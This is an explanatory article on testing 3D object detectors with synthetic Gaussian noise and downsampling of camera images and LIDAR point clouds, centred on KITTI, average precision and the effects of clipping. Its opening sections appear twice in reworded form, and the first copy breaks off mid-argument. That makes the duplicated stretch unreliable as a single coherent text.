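# Synthetic sensor corruption for testing perception: Gaussian noise and downsampling in RGB images and LIDAR point clouds

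## Why perception systems are tested on damaged sensor data

A perception system is the part of a self-driving car or robot that uses raw sensor readings to work out what is around it, including where other cars are, how big they are and which way they face. Engineers build these systems mostly from neural networks, which they train on recordings from ordinary drives and then test on other, similar recordings. These recordings are usually clean. On the road, the system may also have to cope with darkness, rain, a dirty lens, electrical noise or a laser that has stopped working, and a high score on clean data is weak evidence that it will perform well in those conditions.

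Researchers damage clean recordings with software, run the system on the damaged copies and measure how far its accuracy falls. They call the damage a *corruption* if it imitates a fault or bad conditions and isn't designed to exploit a particular model's weaknesses. Two of the simplest corruptions are Gaussian noise, which adds a small random number to each measurement, and downsampling, which discards some of the measurements. Both work on camera images and on data from LIDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses.

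### What the sensors record

A computer represents an RGB image as a table of whole numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, ranging from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the maximum). The standard example in this field is the driving dataset KITTI. *Vision meets Robotics*, by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, describes how it was recorded from a Volkswagen station wagon in and around Karlsruhe, Germany. After correction for lens distortion, a KITTI image has about half a million pixels, or about 1.5 million numbers. The car carried several cameras, but a detector usually works from one front-facing colour image at a time.

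The car's LIDAR has a stack of 64 lasers that spins ten times a second. Each laser, or *beam*, traces one ring of points around the car per turn. KITTI stores each turn, or sweep, as a *point cloud*, which is a list of about 120,000 points. Each point has three coordinates in metres (x forward, y left, z up) and a fourth number for how strongly the surface reflected the pulse. Unlike an image, a point cloud has no grid, so its rows can be shuffled without changing the scene.

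Point clouds are also sparse, and they get sparser with distance. If a LIDAR sensor's 64 beams are spread evenly over a vertical field of view of 26.8 degrees, neighbouring beams are a little over 0.4 degrees apart. At 50 metres, the gap between them is about 37 centimetres, so about four beams hit a car of ordinary height.

The scanner triggers the cameras each time it faces forward, so an image and its matching sweep show nearly the same moment. Geiger and colleagues also measured the sensors' relative positions and orientations, which lets a programmer calculate which pixel a given LIDAR point falls on.

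### How a detector earns its score

A 3D object detector takes in sensor data and returns a list of boxes, each with a class (car, pedestrian, cyclist), position, length, width, height, heading and confidence score. The KITTI benchmark has 7,481 training frames and 7,518 test frames but no official validation set, so researchers usually split the training frames into 3,712 for training and 3,769 for validation. *Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Simonelli, Rota Bulò and colleagues, 2019) uses the same split. Corruption tests on KITTI mostly use the 3,769 validation frames, which anyone can alter and rescore as often as they like.

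The KITTI benchmark counts a predicted box as correct if it overlaps enough with the box a human annotator drew. The measure of overlap is intersection over union, which is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. The threshold is 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists.

The threshold of 0.7 allows only small errors in position. If a predicted box has exactly the right dimensions and heading but is off by a distance *d* along a side of length *L*, the overlap is (*L* − *d*)/(*L* + *d*), which drops below 0.7 once *d* exceeds about 0.18 *L*. For a box 3.9 metres long and 1.6 metres wide, about the size of a KITTI car, that allows an error of 69 centimetres lengthwise but only 28 sideways. This is a large part of why LIDAR matters so much on KITTI. A single camera has to infer distance,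 and *Monocular 3D Object Detection and Box Fitting Trained End-to-End Using Intersection-over-Union Loss* (2019) reports that a depth error of one percent is often enough to miss the threshold. At 40 metres that is 40 centimetres, which is too much for a car crossing the road side-on.

Average precision (AP) then combines two quantities. *Precision* is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and *recall* is the share of the labelled objects that it found. Accept only the boxes with the highest confidence and precision is usually high and recall low; accept more and recall rises while precision tends to fall. AP averages the precision over a fixed set *R* of recall levels:

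$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\ \max_{r' \ge r}\ \rho(r')$$

Here ρ(r′) is the precision at recall r′, and the maximum gives each recall level the highest precision at that recall or above. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

KITTI originally used eleven recall levels for *R*, starting from zero. Simonelli and colleagues pointed out that a single correct box in each difficulty class then earns full marks at the lowest level, which gives an AP of 1/11, or about 9%, for the whole dataset. Several published camera-only detectors scored less than that. To fix this, the KITTI organisers switched to forty levels that leave out zero on 8 October 2019, according to cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, the rules page on the dataset's website. Scores from before and after the switch are not directly comparable.

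The same rules sort objects into easy, moderate and hard by their height in the image and by how much of them is hidden or cut off. An easy object is at least 40 pixels tall and fully visible, while a moderate one may be 25 pixels tall and partly hidden. The moderate level decides the ranking. Papers also tend to report two scores, one for the overlap of the boxes in three dimensions and one for the bird's-eye view, which compares only their footprints on the ground plane, so errors in height don't affect it.

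AP also depends on a detector's confidence scores, not only on where it places its boxes. When Simonelli and colleagues replaced their own detector's confidence scores with random numbers, its 3D AP for cars of moderate difficulty fell from 14.98 to 2.37. A corruption could presumably lower AP partly by scrambling the confidences, even if the boxes stay roughly where they were.

### Why cameras and LIDAR go together

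A camera records colour and texture in fine detail, but it does not measure distance directly and it depends on the light. LIDAR measures distance directly and works at night, but it does not record colour and returns few points from distant objects. It is also expensive. *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of a camera at 100 to 1,000 dollars and that of a LIDAR at 10,000 to 100,000 dollars.

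A *fusion detector* takes both camera images and LIDAR point clouds as input. In *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a system on clean data with each sensor alone and with both. They used nuScenes, a later and larger driving dataset with six cameras and a 32-beam LIDAR. The camera version reached a mean AP of 53.27, the LIDAR version 65.08 and the fused version 70.52.

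Corruption tests bear more directly on a second reason for fusing sensors, which is that one sensor can cover for the other when it fails. *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (Kim and Ghosh, 2019) separates the *complementary* information that only one sensor has, such as colour or depth, from the *shared* information that both have, such as the presence of an object. Complementary information should raise accuracy, and shared information should let the system cope with the failure of one sensor.

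Two sensors together never carry less information about a target than either one alone, but this theorem does not guarantee that a network combining them will keep working when one fails. If the stronger sensor always works in the training data, nothing in training pushes the network to keep the weaker one as a backup. Testers can check whether it has done so by corrupting one sensor's data and measuring the network's performance. Broad tests have given fusion some support. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found that fusion detectors were more robust than the alternatives and that camera-only detectors were extremely vulnerable to damaged images.

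### Average case and worst case

The usual definition of robustness to such damage comes from image classification, where a network assigns one label to a whole picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, start from a classifier *f*, a distribution *D* that supplies pictures *x* with their correct labels *y*, and a set *C* of corruptions. Ordinary accuracy is the probability that *f*(*x*) = *y*. *Corruption robustness* is

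$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\Big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\Big]$$

A benchmark applies each corruption to the images, measures the model's accuracy, and averages the results over the corruptions. Strictly, each corruption should count in proportion to how often it occurs in the world, but hardly anyone knows those frequencies, and benchmarks generally weight all corruptions equally. The weights can change the average substantially. A model that is 90 percent accurate in light noise and 40 percent accurate in heavy noise averages 65 percent with equal weights, but 89.5 percent if heavy noise occurs one time in a hundred.

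Much of the literature on robustness measures something else, accuracy under *adversarial* perturbation:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big)$$

Here δ is a small change to the input, *b* is a budget that limits its size, and the minimum represents an attacker who searches for the change that most harms this particular classifier. A corruption function does not depend on *f*, so the average is the more natural quantity for weather and worn-out hardware. However, the average can look acceptable even when the system is useless in one of the conditions a car has to drive through.

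The definition carries over to detectors with AP in place of accuracy. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) did this for detection in ordinary images, with fifteen corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich at five strengths each. Dong and colleagues designed 27 types for cameras and LIDAR, and their damaged version of KITTI goes by the name KITTI-C. If AP<sub>c,s</sub> is the score under corruption *c* at severity *s*, their summary figure is

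$$\mathrm{AP}_{\mathrm{cor}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\mathrm{AP}_{c,s}$$

and the relative corruption error is the fraction of the clean score that goes missing, (AP<sub>clean</sub> − AP<sub>cor</sub>)/AP<sub>clean</sub>.

Scores on clean data are a poor substitute for scores on corrupted data. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared image classifiers from AlexNet (2012) to the later ResNet-50. Error on clean images fell from 43.5 to 23.9 percent, but the additional error caused by corruptions, relative to AlexNet's, hardly improved. Song and colleagues' 2026 paper shows a larger discrepancy between two object detectors. On clean KITTI data, for cars of moderate difficulty, their system scored 88.11 and the earlier LoGoNet scored 85.04. Under simulated fog and snow, their system scored 86.71 and LoGoNet scored 62.58.

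That second gap needs a caveat, because some of the detector's robustness comes from pretraining on the kinds of corruption used to test it. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask that nobody train a network on the corruptions that will later test it, because the aim is to measure how it handles unfamiliar damage. Song and colleagues pretrained their image network on the corruption types in the benchmark. The same detector scored 86.81 in simulated rain with that pretraining and 56.76 with generic pretraining.

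### Why the damage comes from software

The direct way to learn how a detector performs in fog is to drive in fog, but the KITTI dataset contains almost none. Geiger and colleagues recorded it in daytime on five days in September and October 2011, and left night, tunnels, fog and rain to future work. Song and colleagues' 2024 survey describes the cost of collecting large noisy datasets from the real world as prohibitive. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2023) attributes the lack of a large real dataset covering a wide range of faults at graded severities to heavy collection costs. Hardware faults are harder to record than bad weather because a team can wait for rain, but it is hard to schedule a laser failure partway through a drive.

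Some datasets contain real recordings made in bad conditions, including snow. *MultiCorrupt* (2024), a benchmark for fusion detectors, uses synthetic corruption instead, on the grounds that these datasets cover few scenarios and differ considerably from the standard ones. If a detector does badly on a snow dataset, the cause may be the snow, or it may be the different scanner and roads.

Synthetic corruption also lets testers reuse existing labels. A frame can't be used to score a detector until someone has drawn boxes around the objects in it, and KITTI's benchmark has about 80,000 labelled objects. Adding noise to a recording does not move the cars, so the original boxes stay valid. Recordings made in real fog would need new labels, drawn by people looking at foggy data, and even in KITTI's clear daylight, humans failed to recognise about 2 percent of the boxes in the hard class. When synthetic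 corruption is severe, though, a box may remain around a distant car that has lost nearly all of its points, and missing that car reflects the lost information more than any flaw in the detector.

To my mind the strongest argument is the comparison itself.

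## Why perception systems are tested on damaged sensor data

A perception system is the part of a self-driving car or robot that turns raw sensor readings into a description of its surroundings, such as the position, size and heading of other cars. Engineers build these systems mostly from neural networks, which they train on recordings from ordinary drives and test on separate recordings of the same kind, usually clean ones. On the road, darkness, rain, a dirty lens, electrical noise or a failed laser can degrade the sensor data, and a high score on clean recordings is weak evidence that the system will still work well in these conditions.

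Researchers damage clean recordings with software, run the system on the damaged copies and measure how much its accuracy falls. They call the change a *corruption* if it imitates a fault or bad conditions and does not target the weak points of one model. Two of the simplest corruptions are Gaussian noise, which adds a small random number to each measurement, and downsampling, which discards some of the measurements. Both work on camera images and on the output of LIDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses.

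### What the sensors record

A computer stores an RGB image as a table of whole numbers, with three for each pixel: red, green and blue. Each number runs from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the maximum). The standard example in this field is the driving dataset KITTI, which Geiger, Lenz and colleagues recorded from a Volkswagen station wagon in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, and described in *Vision meets Robotics*. After correction for lens distortion, a KITTI image has about half a million pixels, or about 1.5 million numbers. The car carried several cameras, but a detector usually works from one front-facing colour image at a time.

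The car's LIDAR stacks 64 lasers one above another and spins them ten times a second. Each laser, or *beam*, traces one ring of points around the car per turn. KITTI stores each turn, called a sweep, as a *point cloud*, which is a list of about 120,000 points. Each point has three coordinates in metres (x forward, y left, z up) and a fourth number for how strongly the surface reflected the pulse. The points are not arranged in a grid like the pixels of an image, so they can be listed in any order without changing the scene.

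Point clouds are also sparse, and they get sparser with distance. The 64 beams span a vertical field of view of 26.8 degrees, so if they are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are a little over 0.4 degrees apart. At 50 metres, the gap between them is about 37 centimetres, so about four beams hit a car of ordinary height.

The scanner triggers the cameras each time it faces forward, so an image and a sweep show nearly the same moment. Geiger and colleagues also measured the sensors' relative positions and orientations, so a programmer can calculate which pixel a point falls on.

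### How a detector earns its score

A 3D object detector takes in sensor data and returns a list of boxes, each with a class (car, pedestrian, cyclist), a position, a length, width and height, a heading, and a confidence score. The KITTI benchmark has 7,481 training frames and 7,518 test frames, but no official validation set. Researchers therefore split the training frames into 3,712 for training and 3,769 for validation. *Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Simonelli, Rota Bulò et al., 2019) uses the same split. Corruption tests on KITTI mostly use the 3,769 validation frames, which anyone can alter and rescore as often as they like.

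To decide whether a predicted box is right, the benchmark compares it with the box a human annotator drew. It uses intersection over union, which is the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. This is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. KITTI requires 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists.

An overlap threshold of 0.7 leaves little room for error in position. If a predicted box has exactly the right dimensions and heading but is off by a distance *d* along a side of length *L*, the overlap is (*L* − *d*)/(*L* + *d*), which drops below 0.7 once *d* exceeds about 0.18 *L*. For a box 3.9 metres long and 1.6 metres wide, about the size of a KITTI car, that allows an error of 69 centimetres lengthwise but only 28 sideways. This is a large part of why LIDAR matters so much on KITTI, since a single camera has to infer distance. *Monocular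 3D Object Detection and Box Fitting Trained End-to-End Using Intersection-over-Union Loss* (2019) reports that a depth error of one percent is often enough to miss the threshold. At 40 metres, one percent is 40 centimetres, which exceeds the sideways limit for a car crossing the road side-on.

Average precision (AP) then combines two quantities. *Precision* is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and *recall* is the share of the labelled objects that it found. Accept only the boxes with the highest confidence and precision is usually high and recall low; accept more and recall rises while precision tends to fall. AP averages the precision over a fixed set *R* of recall levels:

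$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\ \max_{r' \ge r}\ \rho(r')$$

Here $\rho(r')$ is the precision at recall $r'$, and the maximum gives each recall level the best precision at that recall or higher. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

KITTI's original *R* had eleven recall levels, starting from zero. Simonelli and colleagues pointed out that a single correct box in each difficulty class then earns full precision at the lowest level, which gives an AP of 1/11, or about 9%, for the whole dataset. Several published camera-only detectors scored less than that. To fix this, the KITTI organisers switched to forty levels that exclude zero on 8 October 2019, according to cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, the rules page on the site that hosts the dataset. Scores from before and after the switch are not directly comparable.

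The same rules sort objects into easy, moderate and hard by their height in the image and by how much of them is hidden or cut off. An easy object is at least 40 pixels tall and fully visible, while a moderate one may be as short as 25 pixels and partly hidden. The moderate score decides the ranking. Papers also tend to report two scores, one for the overlap of the boxes in three dimensions and one for the bird's-eye view, where only the footprints on the ground plane have to match and an error in height does not lower the score.

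AP also depends on a detector's confidence scores. When Simonelli and colleagues replaced their own detector's scores with random numbers, its 3D AP for moderate-difficulty cars fell from 14.98 to 2.37. A corruption could presumably do some of its harm in the same way, by scrambling the scores while leaving the boxes roughly in place.

### Why cameras and LIDAR go together

A camera records colour and texture in fine detail, but it does not measure distance directly and it depends on the light. LIDAR measures distance directly and works at night, but it records no colour and returns few points from far objects. LIDAR is also expensive. *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of a camera at 100 to 1,000 dollars and that of a LIDAR at 10,000 to 100,000 dollars.

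A *fusion detector* takes both camera images and LIDAR point clouds as input. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares camera-only, LIDAR-only and fused versions of one system on nuScenes, a driving dataset with six cameras and a 32-beam LIDAR. On clean data, the camera version reached a mean AP of 53.27, the LIDAR version 65.08 and the fused version 70.52.

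A second reason to fuse sensors, which corruption tests address more directly, is that one sensor should be able to cover for the other when it fails. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, distinguish the *complementary* information that only one sensor has, such as colour or depth, from the *shared* information that both have, such as the presence of an object. Complementary information should raise accuracy, and shared information should provide the backup.

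Two sensors together never carry less information about the target than either carries alone. This theorem concerns what the data contain, so it doesn't guarantee that a network combining both sensors will still work when one is damaged. Nothing in training on clean recordings forces the network to learn to rely on the weaker sensor when the stronger one fails, and testing it on damaged data shows whether it has. Broad tests have given fusion some support. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions* (Dong, Kang et al., 2023) found fusion detectors more robust than the alternatives and camera-only detectors extremely vulnerable to damaged images.

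### Average case and worst case

The usual definition of robustness to such damage comes from image classification, where a network assigns one label to a whole picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, start from a classifier *f*, a distribution *D* that supplies pictures *x* with their correct labels *y*, and a set *C* of corruptions. Ordinary accuracy is the probability that *f*(*x*) = *y*. *Corruption robustness* is

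$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\Big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\Big]$$

A benchmark applies a set of corruptions to the images, measures the model's accuracy under each one, and averages the results. The average should weight each corruption by how often it occurs in the world, but hardly anyone knows those frequencies, and benchmarks generally weight all corruptions equally. The choice of weights can change the score a lot. A model that gets 90 percent right in light noise and 40 percent in heavy noise averages 65 percent with equal weights, but 89.5 percent if heavy noise occurs one time in a hundred.

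Much of the literature on robustness measures something else, accuracy under *adversarial* perturbation:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big)$$

Here δ is a small change to the input, *b* is a budget that limits its size, and the minimum represents an attacker who searches for the change that most harms this particular classifier. A corruption function does not depend on *f*. Weather and worn-out hardware don't target a network's weak spots, so the average is the more natural quantity for them. However, the average can look acceptable even when one condition in the set makes the system useless, and a car may have to drive in that condition.

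The definition carries over to detectors with AP in place of accuracy. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) did this for ordinary images, with fifteen corruptions in the style of Hendrycks and Dietterich at five strengths each. Dong and colleagues designed 27 types for cameras and LIDAR, and their damaged version of KITTI goes by the name KITTI-C. If $\mathrm{AP}_{c,s}$ is the score under corruption *c* at severity *s*, their summary figure is

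$$\mathrm{AP}_{\mathrm{cor}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\mathrm{AP}_{c,s}$$

and the relative corruption error is the fraction of the clean score that goes missing, $(\mathrm{AP}_{\mathrm{clean}} - \mathrm{AP}_{\mathrm{cor}})/\mathrm{AP}_{\mathrm{clean}}$.

Accuracy on clean data is a poor substitute for accuracy on corrupted data. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared image classifiers from AlexNet (2012) to the later ResNet-50. The error on clean images fell from 43.5 to 23.9 percent, but the extra error caused by corruptions hardly fell. A 2026 paper by Song and colleagues gives a starker example for detectors, tested on KITTI cars of moderate difficulty. Under simulated fog and snow, their system's score dropped from 88.11 to 86.71, while the score of an earlier system, LoGoNet, dropped from 85.04 to 62.58.

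That second gap needs a caveat, because Song and colleagues pretrained their image network on the same corruption types that the benchmark uses. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train a network on the corruptions that will later test it, since the point is to measure how it handles damage it has not seen. The same detector scored 86.81 in simulated rain with the corruption pretraining and 56.76 with generic pretraining, so some of its robustness came from having already seen the test corruptions.

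### Why the damage comes from software

The direct way to test how a detector handles fog is to record data in fog. The KITTI dataset can't be used for this because Geiger and colleagues recorded it in daytime, on five days in September and October 2011, and left night, tunnels, fog and rain to future work. According to the 2024 survey by Song and colleagues, the cost of collecting large noisy datasets from the real world is prohibitive. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2023) gives heavy collection costs as the reason why no large real dataset covers a wide range of faults at graded severities. Hardware faults are harder to record than bad weather, because a team can wait for rain but can't easily schedule a laser failure partway through a drive.

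Some datasets contain real recordings made in bad conditions such as snow. *MultiCorrupt* (2024), a benchmark for fusion detectors, uses synthetic corruption instead, on the grounds that these datasets cover few scenarios and differ a good deal from the standard ones. A detector that does badly on a snow dataset may be failing because of the snow, or because the scanner and roads are different.

Corrupting an existing recording also avoids the work of labelling new data. A frame cannot be used for scoring until someone has drawn boxes around the objects in it, and KITTI's benchmark has about 80,000 labelled objects. Adding noise does not move the cars, so every box stays valid and the damaged copy needs no new annotation. Recordings made in real fog would have to be annotated by people looking at foggy data, and even in KITTI's daylight, humans failed to recognise about 2 percent of the boxes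 in the hard class. At high severity, however, a box may remain around a distant car that has lost nearly all of its points, and a miss there reflects the missing information more than any flaw in the detector.

Perhaps the best reason to test on synthetically damaged data is that it isolates the effect of the damage. A clean frame and its damaged copy show the same scene in the same light, so any drop in the detector's average precision (AP) comes from the damage. An experimenter can also increase the damage in steps and repeat a test exactly, which is impossible with real weather. However, synthetic damage is not guaranteed to resemble what a real fault does to the data.

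In a 2019 study at the University of Texas at Austin, Taewan Kim and Joydeep Ghosh tested how well AVOD, an open-source detector that combines the camera image with a bird's-eye view of the point cloud, finds cars in corrupted KITTI validation frames. They added Gaussian noise to pixel values and point coordinates, and downsampled the data to 16 of the 64 LIDAR beams and one image row in four. They corrupted one sensor at a time, reasoning that different sensors face different problems and rarely at the same moment. Because the noise is random, they ran each evaluation five times and averaged the results. In the worse of the two single-sensor noise tests, the standard detector's 3D AP for cars of moderate difficulty fell from 72.74 to 41.84. They then tried to recover the lost accuracy by training on corrupted data and by changing the layer that merges the two sensor streams.

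## Adding Gaussian noise to RGB images

The random numbers that Kim and Ghosh added to the camera image came from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on zero. Its standard deviation, sigma, sets the strength of the noise: about two thirds of the draws lie within one sigma of zero, and about 95 percent within two. If $I_{p,c}$ is the clean value at pixel *p* in colour channel *c*, the usual version of the operation is

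$$\tilde{I}_{p,c} = \min\big(255,\ \max(0,\ I_{p,c} + \varepsilon_{p,c})\big), \qquad \varepsilon_{p,c} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The minimum and maximum *clip* the sum, so values below 0 become 0 and values above 255 become 255. The program draws noise independently for each of the three numbers in every pixel, so the error in a pixel's red value is unrelated to the error in its green value or in the next pixel. The result is coloured speckle. Drawing one number per pixel and adding it to all three channels produces grey speckle instead. This is a harsher test at the same sigma, because averaging the three channels reduces independent noise by a factor of about 1.7 (the square root of three) but does not reduce shared noise.

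### Units, rounding and file formats

The scale of sigma is one of several small coding decisions that change what the test measures. Some programs keep pixel values between 0 and 255, and others divide them by 255 first. PyTorch's *GaussianNoise* function takes sigma on the 0 to 1 scale even when the image is stored as integers, so its default of 0.1 equals 25.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. Image networks also usually normalize their input by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.225 on the 0 to 1 scale. Noise with a sigma of 0.1 is more than four times weaker when added after this step than before it.

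An ordinary image file stores whole numbers, so the program has to round the noisy values. Rounding moves a value by at most half a level, which is negligible next to any sigma that testers use. The order of clipping and conversion matters much more, because if the program converts to 8-bit numbers before clipping, values outside the range can wrap around, so that 260 becomes 4. At Kim and Ghosh's sigma of about 191, wrapping would spread the values almost evenly between 0 and 255 whatever the original picture was, so a detector's failure on such data would not measure its robustness to Gaussian noise.

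The file format can corrupt the image further. Hendrycks and Dietterich made their benchmark, ImageNet-C, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and saved the corrupted copies as lightly compressed JPEGs. They acknowledge that this compression slightly corrupts the images with Gaussian noise too. JPEG works on blocks of eight by eight pixels and discards some of the fine detail in each. Noise drawn independently for each pixel is mostly fine detail, so compression removes part of it and spreads the rest across the block.

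This second corruption affects scores. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, mention an earlier finding that networks do worse on the saved files than on images corrupted in memory. They still used the saved files, as the benchmark's creators advise, so that everyone tests on identical images.

Generating the noise during the test avoids the JPEG problem but makes the noise differ from run to run, which is why Kim and Ghosh averaged five runs. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026), a study of vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, instead corrupted each image once and gave every method the same copy, so no method could benefit from an easier noise pattern.

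### What clipping does at high sigma

Kim and Ghosh set sigma to 0.75 × 255, or about 191, which is three quarters of the pixel range. They chose the factor of 0.75 by experiment. They describe adding the noise directly to the pixel values and do not mention clipping. At this strength, the test looks very different with clipping than without it.

If the program clips, a quarter of mid-grey values (127.5) land on 0 and another quarter on 255, because each end of the range is only two thirds of a standard deviation away. Clipping also limits the large errors, which reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 191 to about 104.

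Clipping also shifts the averages. Negative draws leave a black pixel at 0 while positive draws brighten it, so its average rises to about 68. White falls to about 187 because positive draws leave it at 255. The average difference between black and white therefore shrinks from 255 levels to 119, and the picture looks washed out. Small differences in brightness shrink to a fraction equal to the probability that a value is not clipped. That probability is 50 percent around mid-grey and 41 percent near black or white, so two mid-grey surfaces 20 levels apart end up about 10 apart on average.

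If the program does not clip, contrast is unchanged, but the network receives values outside the range it was trained on. About 95 percent of the values fall between −380 and 380 for black pixels, and between −130 and 640 for white ones. Clipping halves both the noise and the contrast. For an observer that tells two similar greys apart by averaging over a patch, the ratio of contrast to noise is only about 9 percent lower with clipping, so both versions contain almost the same information about the scene. However, a neural network is not an ideal observer, and its response to a value of −300 is hard to predict. A detector's AP under "Gaussian noise with sigma 191" is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows whether the code clips.

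### The five levels of ImageNet-C

Most people judge image noise by the ImageNet-C scale. YAMLE, a machine-learning code library, contains a version of the original ImageNet-C program adapted to other image sizes. For images wider than 64 pixels, it sets sigma to 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and clips the result to that range. Rusak and colleagues list the same five sigma values. The table below shows the effects of clipping, calculated from the normal distribution.

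| Setting | Sigma (0 to 1) | Sigma (pixel values) | Mid-grey values clipped | Average of a black pixel | White minus black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 | 0.08 | 20 | 0% | 8 | 239 |
| Severity 2 | 0.12 | 31 | under 0.01% | 12 | 231 |
| Severity 3 | 0.18 | 46 | 0.5% | 18 | 218 |
| Severity 4 | 0.26 | 66 | 5% | 26 | 202 |
| Severity 5 | 0.38 | 97 | 19% | 39 | 178 |
| Kim and Ghosh | 0.75 | 191 | 50% | 68 | 119 |

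Kim and Ghosh's noise is about twice as strong as the worst ImageNet-C level and nearly ten times as strong as the mildest. Up to ImageNet-C severity 3, clipping barely affects mid-grey areas, so the corruption is close to adding noise to an intact image. At severity 5, the corruption also reduces contrast.

The amount of noise at a given severity level can vary with image size. The YAMLE code uses sigmas of only 0.04 to 0.10 for images of 32 pixels or less, and 0.04 to 0.18 for images of 64 pixels. A small image has fewer pixels over which to average out the errors, so the same sigma would make the task harder. By that logic, a given sigma should do less harm to large objects in a KITTI image, which is over a thousand pixels wide, but a distant car 25 pixels tall should be about as vulnerable as a small image.

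Even this range of noise sharply reduces the accuracy of a network trained on clean images. Rusak and colleagues found that the standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.1 percent of clean images but only 29.3 percent of images with Gaussian noise, averaged over the five levels.

### How a real camera makes noise

Hendrycks and Dietterich justify the corruption by noting that Gaussian noise can appear in low light. However, the size of real low-light camera noise depends on brightness, and the noise is no longer independent across pixels by the time it reaches the final image.

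Light arrives as separate photons at random moments. If a pixel collects *n* photons on average, the count varies from one exposure to the next with a standard deviation of √*n*. This is *shot noise*, and no improvement to the sensor can remove it. With 10,000 photons the error is 1 percent of the signal, and with 100 photons it is 10 percent. The electronics that convert the collected charge into a number add a further error, *read noise*, which does not depend on the light. Variances of independent errors add up, which gives the standard model of a raw sensor value. *Raw* means the signal before the camera processes it into a picture. *Combining Pre- and Post-Demosaicking Noise Removal for RAW Video* (2024) writes it as

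$$x_{\text{read}} \sim \mathcal{N}(x_{\text{true}} + O,\ a\,x_{\text{true}} + b)$$

The shot noise contributes *a* times the signal, the read noise contributes the constant *b*, and a Gaussian approximates the photon counts. The sensor adds a fixed offset *O* to keep noise from pushing dark values below zero. Finished images have no such offset, so black pixels brighten when the program adds simulated noise and clips negative values to zero.

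*Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (2025) measures the noise constants of a prototype camera. It plots the variance of each pixel's value against its average across 100 images taken under identical conditions, then fits a straight line. The slope gives the shot noise and the intercept gives the read noise. The paper then adds noise from the fitted model to clean synthetic images to simulate that camera's noise.

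In very dark scenes even this model is too simple. *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) splits the noise into shot noise, read noise, row noise and the rounding error from digital conversion. Measurements showed that the read noise had longer tails than a Gaussian, so very large errors were more common. Row noise shifts a whole row of pixels together, which creates horizontal stripes that noise drawn independently for each pixel would almost never produce.

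The camera then turns the raw signal into an RGB image, and each step alters the noise. Most sensors record one colour per pixel, with green at half the positions and red and blue at a quarter each. *Demosaicing* fills in the missing colours from neighbouring pixels. In the simplest method, a missing green value is the average of its four green neighbours, so its noise has half the standard deviation of theirs and a correlation of 0.5 with the noise in each. Noise that was independent in the raw signal therefore becomes patterned and correlated between neighbouring pixels. White balance corrects for the colour of the light by multiplying the red and blue channels, which also multiplies their noise. Noise reduction and JPEG compression blur the remaining noise into blotches.

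The gamma curve brightens dark tones to suit displays and human eyes. It is roughly a power of 1/2.2, so it is steep in the shadows and flat in the highlights. Shot noise in the raw signal grows as the square root of brightness, and the curve nearly cancels that growth. After gamma, pure shot noise is only about 20 percent larger at 1 percent of full brightness than at 50 percent, so a single sigma for the whole image describes it fairly well. A single sigma describes read noise poorly, because the curve amplifies a constant raw error more than eight times as much at 1 percent brightness as at 50 percent. As a result, real night images are noisiest in the dark areas. Independent draws also leave out the correlation between neighbouring pixels, which is probably the larger discrepancy.

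ImageNet-C has a separate corruption for shot noise. The code draws a random photon count for each pixel value, with white representing an average of 60 photons at severity 1 and 3 at severity 5. Black pixels correctly stay black. But the code applies the noise to finished images, after the gamma curve, so it treats display values as amounts of light.

### Tests that put the noise in the raw signal

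Some recent benchmarks add noise before the camera's processing, so that the processing acts on the noise too. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) introduces RAW-Bench, which applies sensor noise, sensor damage, blur, weather and lighting changes to raw images. It uses one converted raw dataset to test object detection and another to test segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. According to the paper, earlier robustness benchmarks mostly start from finished images. RAW-Bench leaves out faults that arise in the processing itself, such as a wrong white balance.

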